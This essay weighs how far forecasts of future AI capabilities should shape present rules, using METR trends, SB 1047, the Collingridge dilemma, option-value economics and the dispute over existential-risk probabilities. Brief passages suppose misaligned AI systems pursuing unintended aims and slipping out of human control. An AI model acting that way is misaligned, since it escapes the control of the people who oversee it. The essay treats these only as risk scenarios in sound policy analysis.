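# How much weight predictions of future AI capabilities should get in policy decisions today

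## What is an argument from future AI capabilities?

An argument from future AI capabilities is a case for or against a present rule, based on what people expect AI systems to be able to do later. A capability is a task that an AI system can perform, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Supporters and opponents of rules both use these arguments wherever legislators or judges make decisions that will still bind people in a few years, including in copyright lawsuits, policy on biological weapons, and bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

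A recent argument for a rule comes from Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, includes a chart of how well the company's models predict text. Pachocki expected further progress to bring "further transformative capabilities", though he did not claim to know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits that none of them would cross until people can monitor AI behaviour better.

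A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had argued in the other direction. It told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could bring more than 5% in additional economic growth over three years, and that limits on US electricity supply threatened this opportunity. People can use that forecast to argue for removing rules that slow the building of power stations.

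### The five links

Each of these arguments runs from a forecast to a decision, and it needs five links to get there:

1. Developers will build the capability, by a certain time.
2. People will use it.
3. That use will cause the stated harm or benefit.
4. The proposed rule will change the outcome.
5. Acting later would be worse than acting now.

In an argument against a rule, the last two are instead that the rule would block the benefit and that it would be repealed too late or never.

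Even a confident forecast of an AI capability doesn't settle what people will do with it. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of imagined futures for testing policies, treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties. Two of its five scenarios assume the same slowdown in AI progress and have about equally good models. In one, few organisations adopt AI, the economy gains little and job losses stay within certain sectors. In the other, adoption is significant, many more people lose their jobs, and security measures struggle to contain the harms.

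The links also combine in a way that simple arithmetic brings out. The expected benefit of a rule against some harm is roughly

An argument from future AI capabilities supports a rule today on the grounds that AI may gain a certain capability by a certain date and that its use may cause harm. The expected harm that the rule prevents is the product of five factors: the probability that AI has the capability by that date, the probability that the capability is used if it exists, the probability that its use causes harm, the size of that harm, and the share of the harm that the rule prevents.

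Suppose one analyst is 90% sure of the capability, 80% sure that people will use it and 50% sure that use will do the harm. The chance of harm is then 36%, and a rule that would prevent a twentieth of the harm has an expected benefit of 1.8% of the harm. A second analyst thinks the capability is 20% likely and agrees on the other two probabilities, so the chance of harm is 8%. If this analyst has a rule that would prevent half the harm, its expected benefit is 4%, more than twice as much, even though the capability is less likely. The probabilities have to be conditional, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who multiplies five separate guesses as if they were independent can make almost any future look unlikely. The timing link is then a comparison of this expected benefit, minus the rule's costs, with the same figure for a rule adopted later.

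California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, had this weakness. The policy analyst Dean Ball discusses the bill in *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In 2024 he suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks, but he was not confident enough about when, or in what form, to support a law. He was reassured because models could not yet reason, meaning reflect, catch their mistakes and backtrack, and he publicly promised to change his position if they gained that ability. OpenAI released o1, a model with that ability, in September 2024. A year later Ball backed the bill's successor, SB 53.

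So the people who had warned that more dangerous capabilities were close had a good case on that point, but the rule itself was poorly suited to regulating those capabilities. SB 1047 would have written into statute a threshold in training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Ball judges that this threshold was out of date before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that same month. The likely reason is that o1's gains came largely from practice at reasoning and from longer computation when answering, so the size of the training run had become a worse guide to what a model could do.

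In that case, the rule was only weakly linked to the outcome. A rule can also have no effect on the outcome at all. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, describes a team that took a publicly available model and trained it further on published conversations with a leading system. For $300 they produced Vicuna, a model they claimed was not far below the best of its time. If dangerous capabilities spread like that, a rule covering only a few large companies would not stop them, even if the forecast behind it were exact. A limit on a single company has a similar problem, because its rivals carry on. This helps explain why AI executives and researchers have urged governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

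### Measured trends, new abilities and undated possibilities

Some claims about future AI capabilities have much stronger evidence than others. The best-supported extend a trend in past measurements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. The Government Office for Science puts the time horizon on software tasks at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold in a year.

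Policymakers can trust the growth rate in METR's time horizon trend more than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, that error would move the date on which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

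Extending a trend line also misses any later change in its slope. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting the horizon for the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she guessed 24 because recent progress looked faster. Within two months she thought even 24 was much too conservative. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error in OpenAI's text-prediction figures fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

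METR's trend mostly covers tasks whose success a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task that calls for judgement, its staff found none of the designs useful. An argument that uses the software trend to draw a conclusion about, say, legal judgement goes beyond its evidence.

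Pachocki's proposal goes on to predict a new kind of ability, which is a different and riskier exercise. His measure, log-perplexity, is based on the probability that a model gives to each token (a fragment of text) that actually comes next. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over a text. Lower is better, and a score of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one half. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.7. But as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the measure tracks prediction of the next token, not success at tasks, although it has matched how capable models seem in use surprisingly well.

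The forecast can fail in the step from score to ability. In Macgillivray's example, models added and subtracted three-digit numbers no better than chance until they suddenly did much better, and nobody could predict when the jump would come. A single numerical limit also raises a practical problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Its models therefore score lower per token, and the limit would look much closer for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, which might address this.

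Some possibilities have no date. *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a future in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and in which misaligned systems (ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend) pose severe risks. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios "not predictions" and declines to estimate how likely each one is. Such scenarios are a reasonable way to test whether a policy would survive a surprise, but they do not supply the first link of an argument, because a possible event may happen next year or never. Whether a grave enough harm can make up for the missing date is a separate dispute. Undated hopes have the same weakness when used to argue against rules. Macgillivray mentions company leaders who predict that future AI may respect human rights better than today's does. Since nobody knows when or if that will happen, he would hold developers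 and users to human rights standards in the meantime.

### Hypothetical to whom?

People on opposite sides of a debate can honestly disagree about whether a capability already exists. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that the two companies have models far more powerful than the ones they have released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, also said that these models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

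The sources are anonymous, but other evidence supports them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. In August, Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and that the company had no plans to release. In the replies that Mills printed, neither company's spokesperson disputed the gap.

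An ability that a legislator calls speculative may therefore be missing from every model on sale but already present in a laboratory model. Many people underestimate even the public systems. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, though public systems could already do much more.

Outsiders can seldom check a company's claims about its internal models. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Pachocki's chart, which compares an internal model with public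 ones on a single scale, is a rare exception, and he too weighed what it would reveal to competitors. A company arguing for or against a rule can therefore cite results that nobody else has seen. Its claims about its own models are better evidence than an outsider's guess, but much weaker evidence than a measurement that someone else has repeated.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A legislator might decide to wait until the capability and its effects are plain to everyone. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained the problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harms will come and can still change the technology. But "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him. Croy's *Collingridge and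 the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) describes both conditions and Collingridge's example, the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time people understood the harms, so much else depended on the car that changing it had become slow and expensive.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, so time alone does not reveal them. The dilemma is less severe for AI because a laboratory can measure what a model is able to do before anyone outside uses it. The dilemma remains, though, because the laboratory cannot measure in advance what millions of users will do with the model.

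Both sides of an argument about future capabilities can use the dilemma. Opponents of an early rule point out that nobody yet knows the effects, so the third link is a guess. Supporters answer that control will be difficult by the time the effects are known, which is the fifth link.

Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to prefer decisions where people can find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones.

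Croy makes the strong objection that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have predicted the air pollution from cars or worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. So even people who distrust forecasts have to do some forecasting. Croy also thinks Collingridge drew the choice too starkly, because most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could foresee its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the first cars. AI also falls in between, since some trends have been measured but much less is known about how they will affect society.

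### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if lawmakers worked instantly, but law also lags behind technology. Legal scholars call this lag the pacing problem. Marchant (2011) argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. This leaves some problems with obsolete rules and others with no meaningful rules.

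The Delaney Clause is a well-known example of a law becoming obsolete. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

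With AI, the lag matters sooner. If METR's doubling time holds, a bill that takes one year to pass and another to take effect will apply to models with time horizons about a hundred times longer than those its drafters knew. Arguments from future capabilities appeal to lawmakers mainly because a rule that fits only today's models may be out of date on the day it takes effect. SB 1047 shows that planning for future models doesn't guarantee success, since its drafters tried to do that.

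Some of the lag is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries says regulators sometimes hold back because they lack information, and it considers this a good reason to delay. A new technology may fail to catch on, which would waste the work of writing rules for it, and a rule drafted too early may regulate too much or too little.

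## When is it better to act before a capability exists, and when to wait?

Regulators who put off writing rules for a technology that may never catch on are betting that a late rule will do nearly as well as an early one. Economists test bets like this with rough numbers. The simplest version compares a rule now with no rule at all, and the rule is worth adopting if

p · r · L > C

Here p is the probability that the harm happens without the rule, L is the size of the loss, r is the share of the loss that the rule prevents, and C is what the rule costs, including any benefits it blocks. The rule's expected benefit equals its cost when p is C/(r · L), the break-even probability.

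Suppose a legislature worries that AI systems will soon be able to shut down the network a country's banks use to pay one another, which would cost $100 billion. A bill would make AI developers test new models for this ability and check the identity of customers who want access to a model that has it. Compliance would cost $1 billion, and the rule would prevent 40% of the loss. The legislature's advisers put the chance that a developer builds such a model at 50%, the chance that criminals then use it at 40%, and the chance that their attack succeeds at 25%. The probability of a shutdown, p, is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%. The rule's expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.4 × $100 billion = $2 billion, or $1 billion after subtracting the cost. The rule would break even at a probability of 1/40, or 2.5%.

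People who disagree about the forecast can still agree about the rule. A legislator who thinks the harm is 3% likely and one who thinks it is 30% likely should both support the rule, because it is justified if the harm is at least 2.5% likely. Once the capability exists, there is a 10% chance that someone misuses it and the attack succeeds, so the capability itself needs to be only 25% likely. Forecasts of 40% and 90% for the capability therefore lead to the same decision. But if the rule prevented only 5% of the loss, the harm would have to be 20% likely to justify it.

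The same test works for an existing rule that blocks a hoped-for benefit. The benefit replaces the loss, and the protection people would give up replaces the cost. Both uses assume that the probabilities deserve some trust, which many people dispute.

### Adding the option to wait

A legislature can usually vote again next year. Suppose that by then everyone will know whether a developer has built the capability. If nobody has, the legislature drops the bill and saves the $1 billion. If somebody has, the probability of harm rises to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the legislature adopts a late rule that prevents a share s of the loss. The late rule is then worth 0.1 × s × 100 − 1, or 10s − 1. There is a 50% chance of getting to that point, so waiting is worth

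0.5 · (10s − 1)

If the late rule works as well as the early one, s is 0.4 and waiting is worth $1.5 billion, compared with $1 billion for acting now. The $0.5 billion difference is the option value of waiting, the gain from postponing a decision until people know more. It arises because the legislature keeps its $1 billion in the half of cases where the capability doesn't arrive. But late rules are often worse than early ones, and waiting beats acting now only if s is above 0.3. At 0.2, waiting is worth $0.5 billion, half as much as acting now.

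The general condition is short. Let q be the probability that someone builds the capability, and h the probability of harm once it exists. Waiting is better if

(1 − q) · C > q · h · L · (r − s)

The left side is the cost that the legislature saves if the capability doesn't arrive. The right side is the protection that people lose if it does. The forecast of the capability, which made little difference to whether the rule was worth having, makes a big difference here:

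| Chance that a developer builds the capability | Value of acting now ($ billion) | Waiting is better if the late rule prevents more than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 17% of the loss |
| 50% | 1.0 | 30% |
| 70% | 1.8 | 36% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 39% |

At 90%, the legislature already knows most of what it would learn in another year, so waiting is better only if a late rule would be almost as good as an early one. A larger loss also means the late rule must be more effective. If the shutdown would cost $1 trillion, waiting is better only if the late rule prevents more than 39% of that loss.

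A higher cost favours waiting. If the rule cost $3 billion, acting now would lose an expected $1 billion, because the 5% probability of harm would be below the new break-even probability of 7.5%. A year later, if a developer had built the capability, the probability would be 10% and the rule would be worth its cost. So someone can consistently oppose a bill today and support the same bill next year. Ball's change of mind between SB 1047 and SB 53 roughly fits this pattern, although he also preferred the design of the second bill.

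### Lead time

The case for waiting depends mostly on s, the share of the loss a late rule would prevent, and s depends heavily on lead time, the time between deciding on a rule and the rule taking effect. Suppose that once the capability exists, an attack is equally likely at any moment over the next ten years, after which the banks' defences catch up. An early rule would be in force from the start, but a late rule that takes two years to pass and implement would miss the first two years. It would prevent 0.4 × 8/10 = 32% of the loss, and waiting would be slightly better than acting now, by 1.1 to 1. If the dangerous period lasts only five years, the same delay lowers s to 0.4 × 3/5 = 24%, and waiting is worse, by 0.7 to 1. With these numbers, the legislature should act now whenever the lead time is more than a quarter of the dangerous period.

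Any months in which a company keeps the new capability to itself reduce the share s, just as slow drafting does. The share can also collapse at once if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can copy them and no later rule can recall the copies. Below s = 0.1, a late rule costs more than the harm it prevents, so the option to wait has no value.

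Officials can shorten the lead time by doing some of the work in advance. In the five-year case, suppose the legislature spends $100 million now on test methods and trained inspectors, which cuts the lead time from two years to six months. The late rule then prevents 36% of the loss. Waiting is worth $1.3 billion before the cost of preparing and $1.2 billion after it, so preparing and then waiting is better than either acting now or waiting without preparing.

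### Irreversible choices

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefits, which generally justifies restricting it somewhat. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with a single tract of land and two periods. The owner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much the preserved land is worth.

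Fisher admits that cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and then choose the better option. An owner who waits chooses the better option after learning the true value. The owner's average benefit in the second period is E[max(preserve, develop)], where E means the average over what might happen, while the analysts' method gives only max(E[preserve], E[develop]). The first is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value.

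Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result for a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, building now has a net value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net value of $386. Building now is profitable, but the firm gives up the option to wait, which is worth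 more. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sale lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

The value of waiting can be large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) reports simulations in which, for reasonable parameter values, it was best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. The payments bill has that ratio, with an expected benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. But the simulations concern commercial projects whose value rises and falls, and delaying them doesn't usually leave anyone exposed to an attack.

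Waiting has no option value unless people will learn something in the meantime, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis. A legislator who wants to wait should therefore be able to name what people will find out by waiting. The chapter also reports that there is little evidence about how large option value is in practice. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right. If that holds for AI, legislators may gain more from better estimates of L and r than from refining the theory of when to act.

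### Harms, rules and lost benefits

In Arrow and Fisher's land example, only development is irreversible. AI policy is harder because both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. A rule can impose costs that nobody recovers, and waiting can leave room for an attack that does permanent damage. Pindyck (2001) observes in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* that a policy's sunk cost is a reason to wait, while the risk of permanent damage is a reason to act now.

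His example is a pollutant that slowly disappears from the environment, and a $2 billion policy that would end its emission. In an ordinary comparison, the policy's expected benefits exceed its cost by $500 million, so the government should adopt it. But in ten years everyone will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Waiting, and then adopting the policy only if the figure is $30, is better than acting now by $87 million. This assumes the pollutant disappears at 2% a year. At 1%, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million.

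Pindyck also widened the range of possible damage to between zero and $40 a ton, keeping the average at $20. The advantage of waiting rose to $506 million, even though the worst possible damage was now higher. With the average fixed, a wider range mainly increases the possible loss from paying for a policy that turns out to be useless. The legislature in the payments example has the same reason to wait, because all the money it saves by waiting comes from the case where the capability doesn't arrive.

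The option to repeal a rule reduces the regret of acting early if the capability never arrives. Suppose the legislature repeals the payments rule if nobody has built the capability after a year, and developers then save half of the $1 billion cost because they no longer have to pay for staff and checks. Acting now is then worth $1.25 billion instead of $1 billion, and waiting is better only if the late rule prevents more than 35% of the loss. If developers could recover the entire cost, acting now would be worth $1.5 billion, and waiting would be better only if the late rule worked better than the early one.

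Legislatures can be slow to repeal useless rules, as Congress was with the Delaney Clause. If the capability did not arrive but the payments rule stayed in force and cost another $1 billion, acting now would be worth only $0.5 billion, and a late rule would need to prevent just 20% of the loss to match it. Sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, are meant to make that extra cost less likely.

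Lost benefits are often a rule's largest irreversible effect and the hardest to see. If a rule delays a medical treatment by three years, repealing it does nothing for the patients who died in the meantime. The prospect of a rule can also cause such losses. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. If legislators leave such losses out of C, their break-even probability will be too low, and if they ignore the permanence of the harm the rule is meant to prevent, L will be too low and the probability too high.

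### When the prospect of learning calls for caution

People often expect to know much more about a risk in a few years, which can seem a good reason either to be careful until then or to avoid sacrifices that may prove unnecessary. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when each conclusion follows.

In one model, two societies use a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on total use over time. Both face the same risk today, but one expects better scientific information before it has to decide about future use. That prospect has two opposing effects on its use now. It will be able to match later use to the true danger, which makes it better off and so less worried about using the product now. But its future will also vary more with the news, and a society that dislikes such uncertainty will want a safety margin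 and so use less now.

Which effect wins depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let v be the utility, or satisfaction, that people get from consumption. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain. Better information justifies less use now only if

P ≥ 2A

Economists often assume a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, γ. At consumption x, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. Gollier and colleagues mention that several well-known climate models assumed γ = 1, where learning has no effect. This may be why those models found that learning made little difference.

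Irreversibility makes the case for caution stronger. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, the prospect of good information cut present use of a toxic product from 10 units to 4. When people also couldn't remove the product faster than it decayed, use fell below 2. But with γ = 2, information could increase use, and adding the irreversibility made the overall effect ambiguous. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because of other effects such as the wish to transfer more wealth to an uncertain future. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but also identifies a case where it fails.

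So expecting to know more in two years doesn't by itself support either caution or speed about AI. The answer is clearer in the land and factory examples because each involves a single all-or-nothing commitment, and waiting only preserves the choice. Gradual growth in AI use is closer to the toxic product example, since each year's use adds to exposure but also brings benefits that people would otherwise miss.

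### Two models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. It models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, on the reasoning that more capable systems do more harm when people misuse them.

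A sector should switch to a new technology when its immediate gain in output is larger than its expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the chance that a disaster is about to happen, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the harm from being stuck. In one numerical example, society starts with a 20% belief that a disaster will come, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, Bayes' rule lowers that belief to about 8%, so more sectors should switch.

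The best adoption path is slow at first and then speeds up. On that path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. When the potential damage is large, a better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth raises the damage from a disaster. A short delay also sacrifices less when growth is faster, since so much of the benefit lies in the future. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

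These figures depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, which was about 10%. They also require the new technology's growth rate to stay below the discount rate, 4% in the example, because otherwise the value of the future becomes infinite. The model therefore cannot represent the very fast growth that some AI companies forecast. They warn that the parameters are hugely uncertain, and add that faster adoption can be best if rules or other measures prevent misuse.

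Their case for regulation is more robust than the number of years. Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt the technology too quickly, and sometimes the most harmful sectors adopt it first. A separate tax for each sector would correct this but would require a lot of information. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors adopt freely and bar high-risk ones from adopting until enough time had passed without a disaster.

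Gans changes one assumption of Acemoglu and Lensman's model, so that society learns about harm from using AI rather than simply as time passes. In the first of two periods, a share x of possible users adopts AI. Full adoption yields a benefit b and, with probability μ, also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, society discovers this after the first period with probability x, so wider adoption makes discovery more likely.

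Suppose the benefit of adopting AI, b, is 1, the damage if it proves harmful, d, is 5, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm, μ, is less than 20%. If people can abandon AI after bad news, adopting it fully for one period is worth 1 − 5μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ), which is positive up to a probability of about 32%. Between 20% and 32%, adoption has an expected loss in the first period, but the value of learning whether AI is harmful outweighs that loss.

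If people cannot abandon AI, the value of adopting a share x is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) · x(1 − x)

where δ is the weight on the second period, here 0.9. This formula applies when a lack of bad news would persuade society to adopt fully. The first term is what adoption would be worth if nobody learned anything. The second is the value of learning, which is highest at half adoption. At x = 0 people have no evidence, and at x = 1 they have the evidence but no choice left. With a 15% probability of harm, society would adopt fully if it couldn't learn, but the formula's best share is about 73%. With 22%, it would not adopt at all without learning, and the best share is about 44%. The possibility of learning makes an optimistic society slower and a mildly pessimistic one faster.

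Gans compares each case with one where nobody can learn, and finds these effects on first-period adoption:

| How society learns | If people can undo adoption | If people cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for mild pessimists |
| From laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly therefore belongs in the bottom right of the table. Both models can be correct, but about different harms. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early use may help people learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as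 harms that are hard to assess without real use. In schools, for example, a trial may show that AI makes assessment harder but miss the new ways of learning that students develop over several years.

Gans's advice best suits harms of a familiar size, which are mostly what concern him. He assumes that full adoption for one period reveals any harm, but some harms take longer to appear. Learning from use also works poorly if the first evidence is the catastrophe itself. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into the payments network without giving criminals the chance to try, but it can't find out how many would try, which is the second of the three probabilities that the legislature multiplied.

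Once a developer has built the capability, the legislature could adopt the rule at once or wait again, until criminals start to use it. Waiting again saves the $1 billion if they never do, which is 60% likely. But it is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the share of losses the rule prevents by less than 6 percentage points, for instance from 36% to somewhere above 30%. Investigators would have to notice the misuse, and the government would have to respond, before much of the damage was done.

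A regulator may not know how fast people will learn, and the companies that know most have reasons to slant what they report. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the policy with the best worst-case result. They found that it can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. Regulators already use something similar in sandboxes, which let companies try new financial or AI products on a limited scale.

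## What can be decided when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

A regulator who chooses the policy with the best worst-case result, as Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest, doesn't need to know how likely the worst case is. Such methods are most attractive for existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Nobody has observed such an event, and experts' estimates of its probability differ by factors of a hundred or more.

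### The dispute over existential-risk estimates

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these estimates at all. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and they don't think a probability alone is one. A forecaster can try to justify a probability with past frequencies, a model of the mechanism, or personal judgement, but they think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

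Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have had one, and changing the definition of "similar" might change the answer by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

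Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids by modelling the mechanism. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't address whether people could control it.

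That leaves personal judgement as a basis for the probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and expert forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

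A forecaster's record on other questions may not show whether to trust their estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better score. The number is that large partly because the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. The stronger objection to relying on track records is that nobody has 1,000 forecasts of events comparable to extinction.

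Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that everyone in the debate makes forecasts, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who claim that restricting AI development would increase the risk. Putting numbers on such claims makes them easier to compare and check. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus forecasters put at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it happened. Wars have many precedents, though, and this question had an answer within weeks, so the example doesn't show that people can forecast extinction.

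Her better argument is that forecasters can identify warning signs. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10% can both estimate in advance the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack on the US power grid. If the attack happens, the person who thought it very unlikely has more reason to reconsider. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they support forecasting AI milestones, but they warn that some milestones mean little. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science.

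In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Matthew Tokson argues that forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction one step at a time. He proposes multiplying the probabilities that developers build AI far more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out. Each step has partial precedents, such as past gains in AI abilities and the species that humans have driven extinct. Evidence on the first step has improved a great deal since 2024. But if forecasters can only place each probability between 10% and 50%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%, a range about as wide as the disagreement among the experts in the tournament.

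Unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is small. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agrees, but thinks policies should also work if the risk is high.

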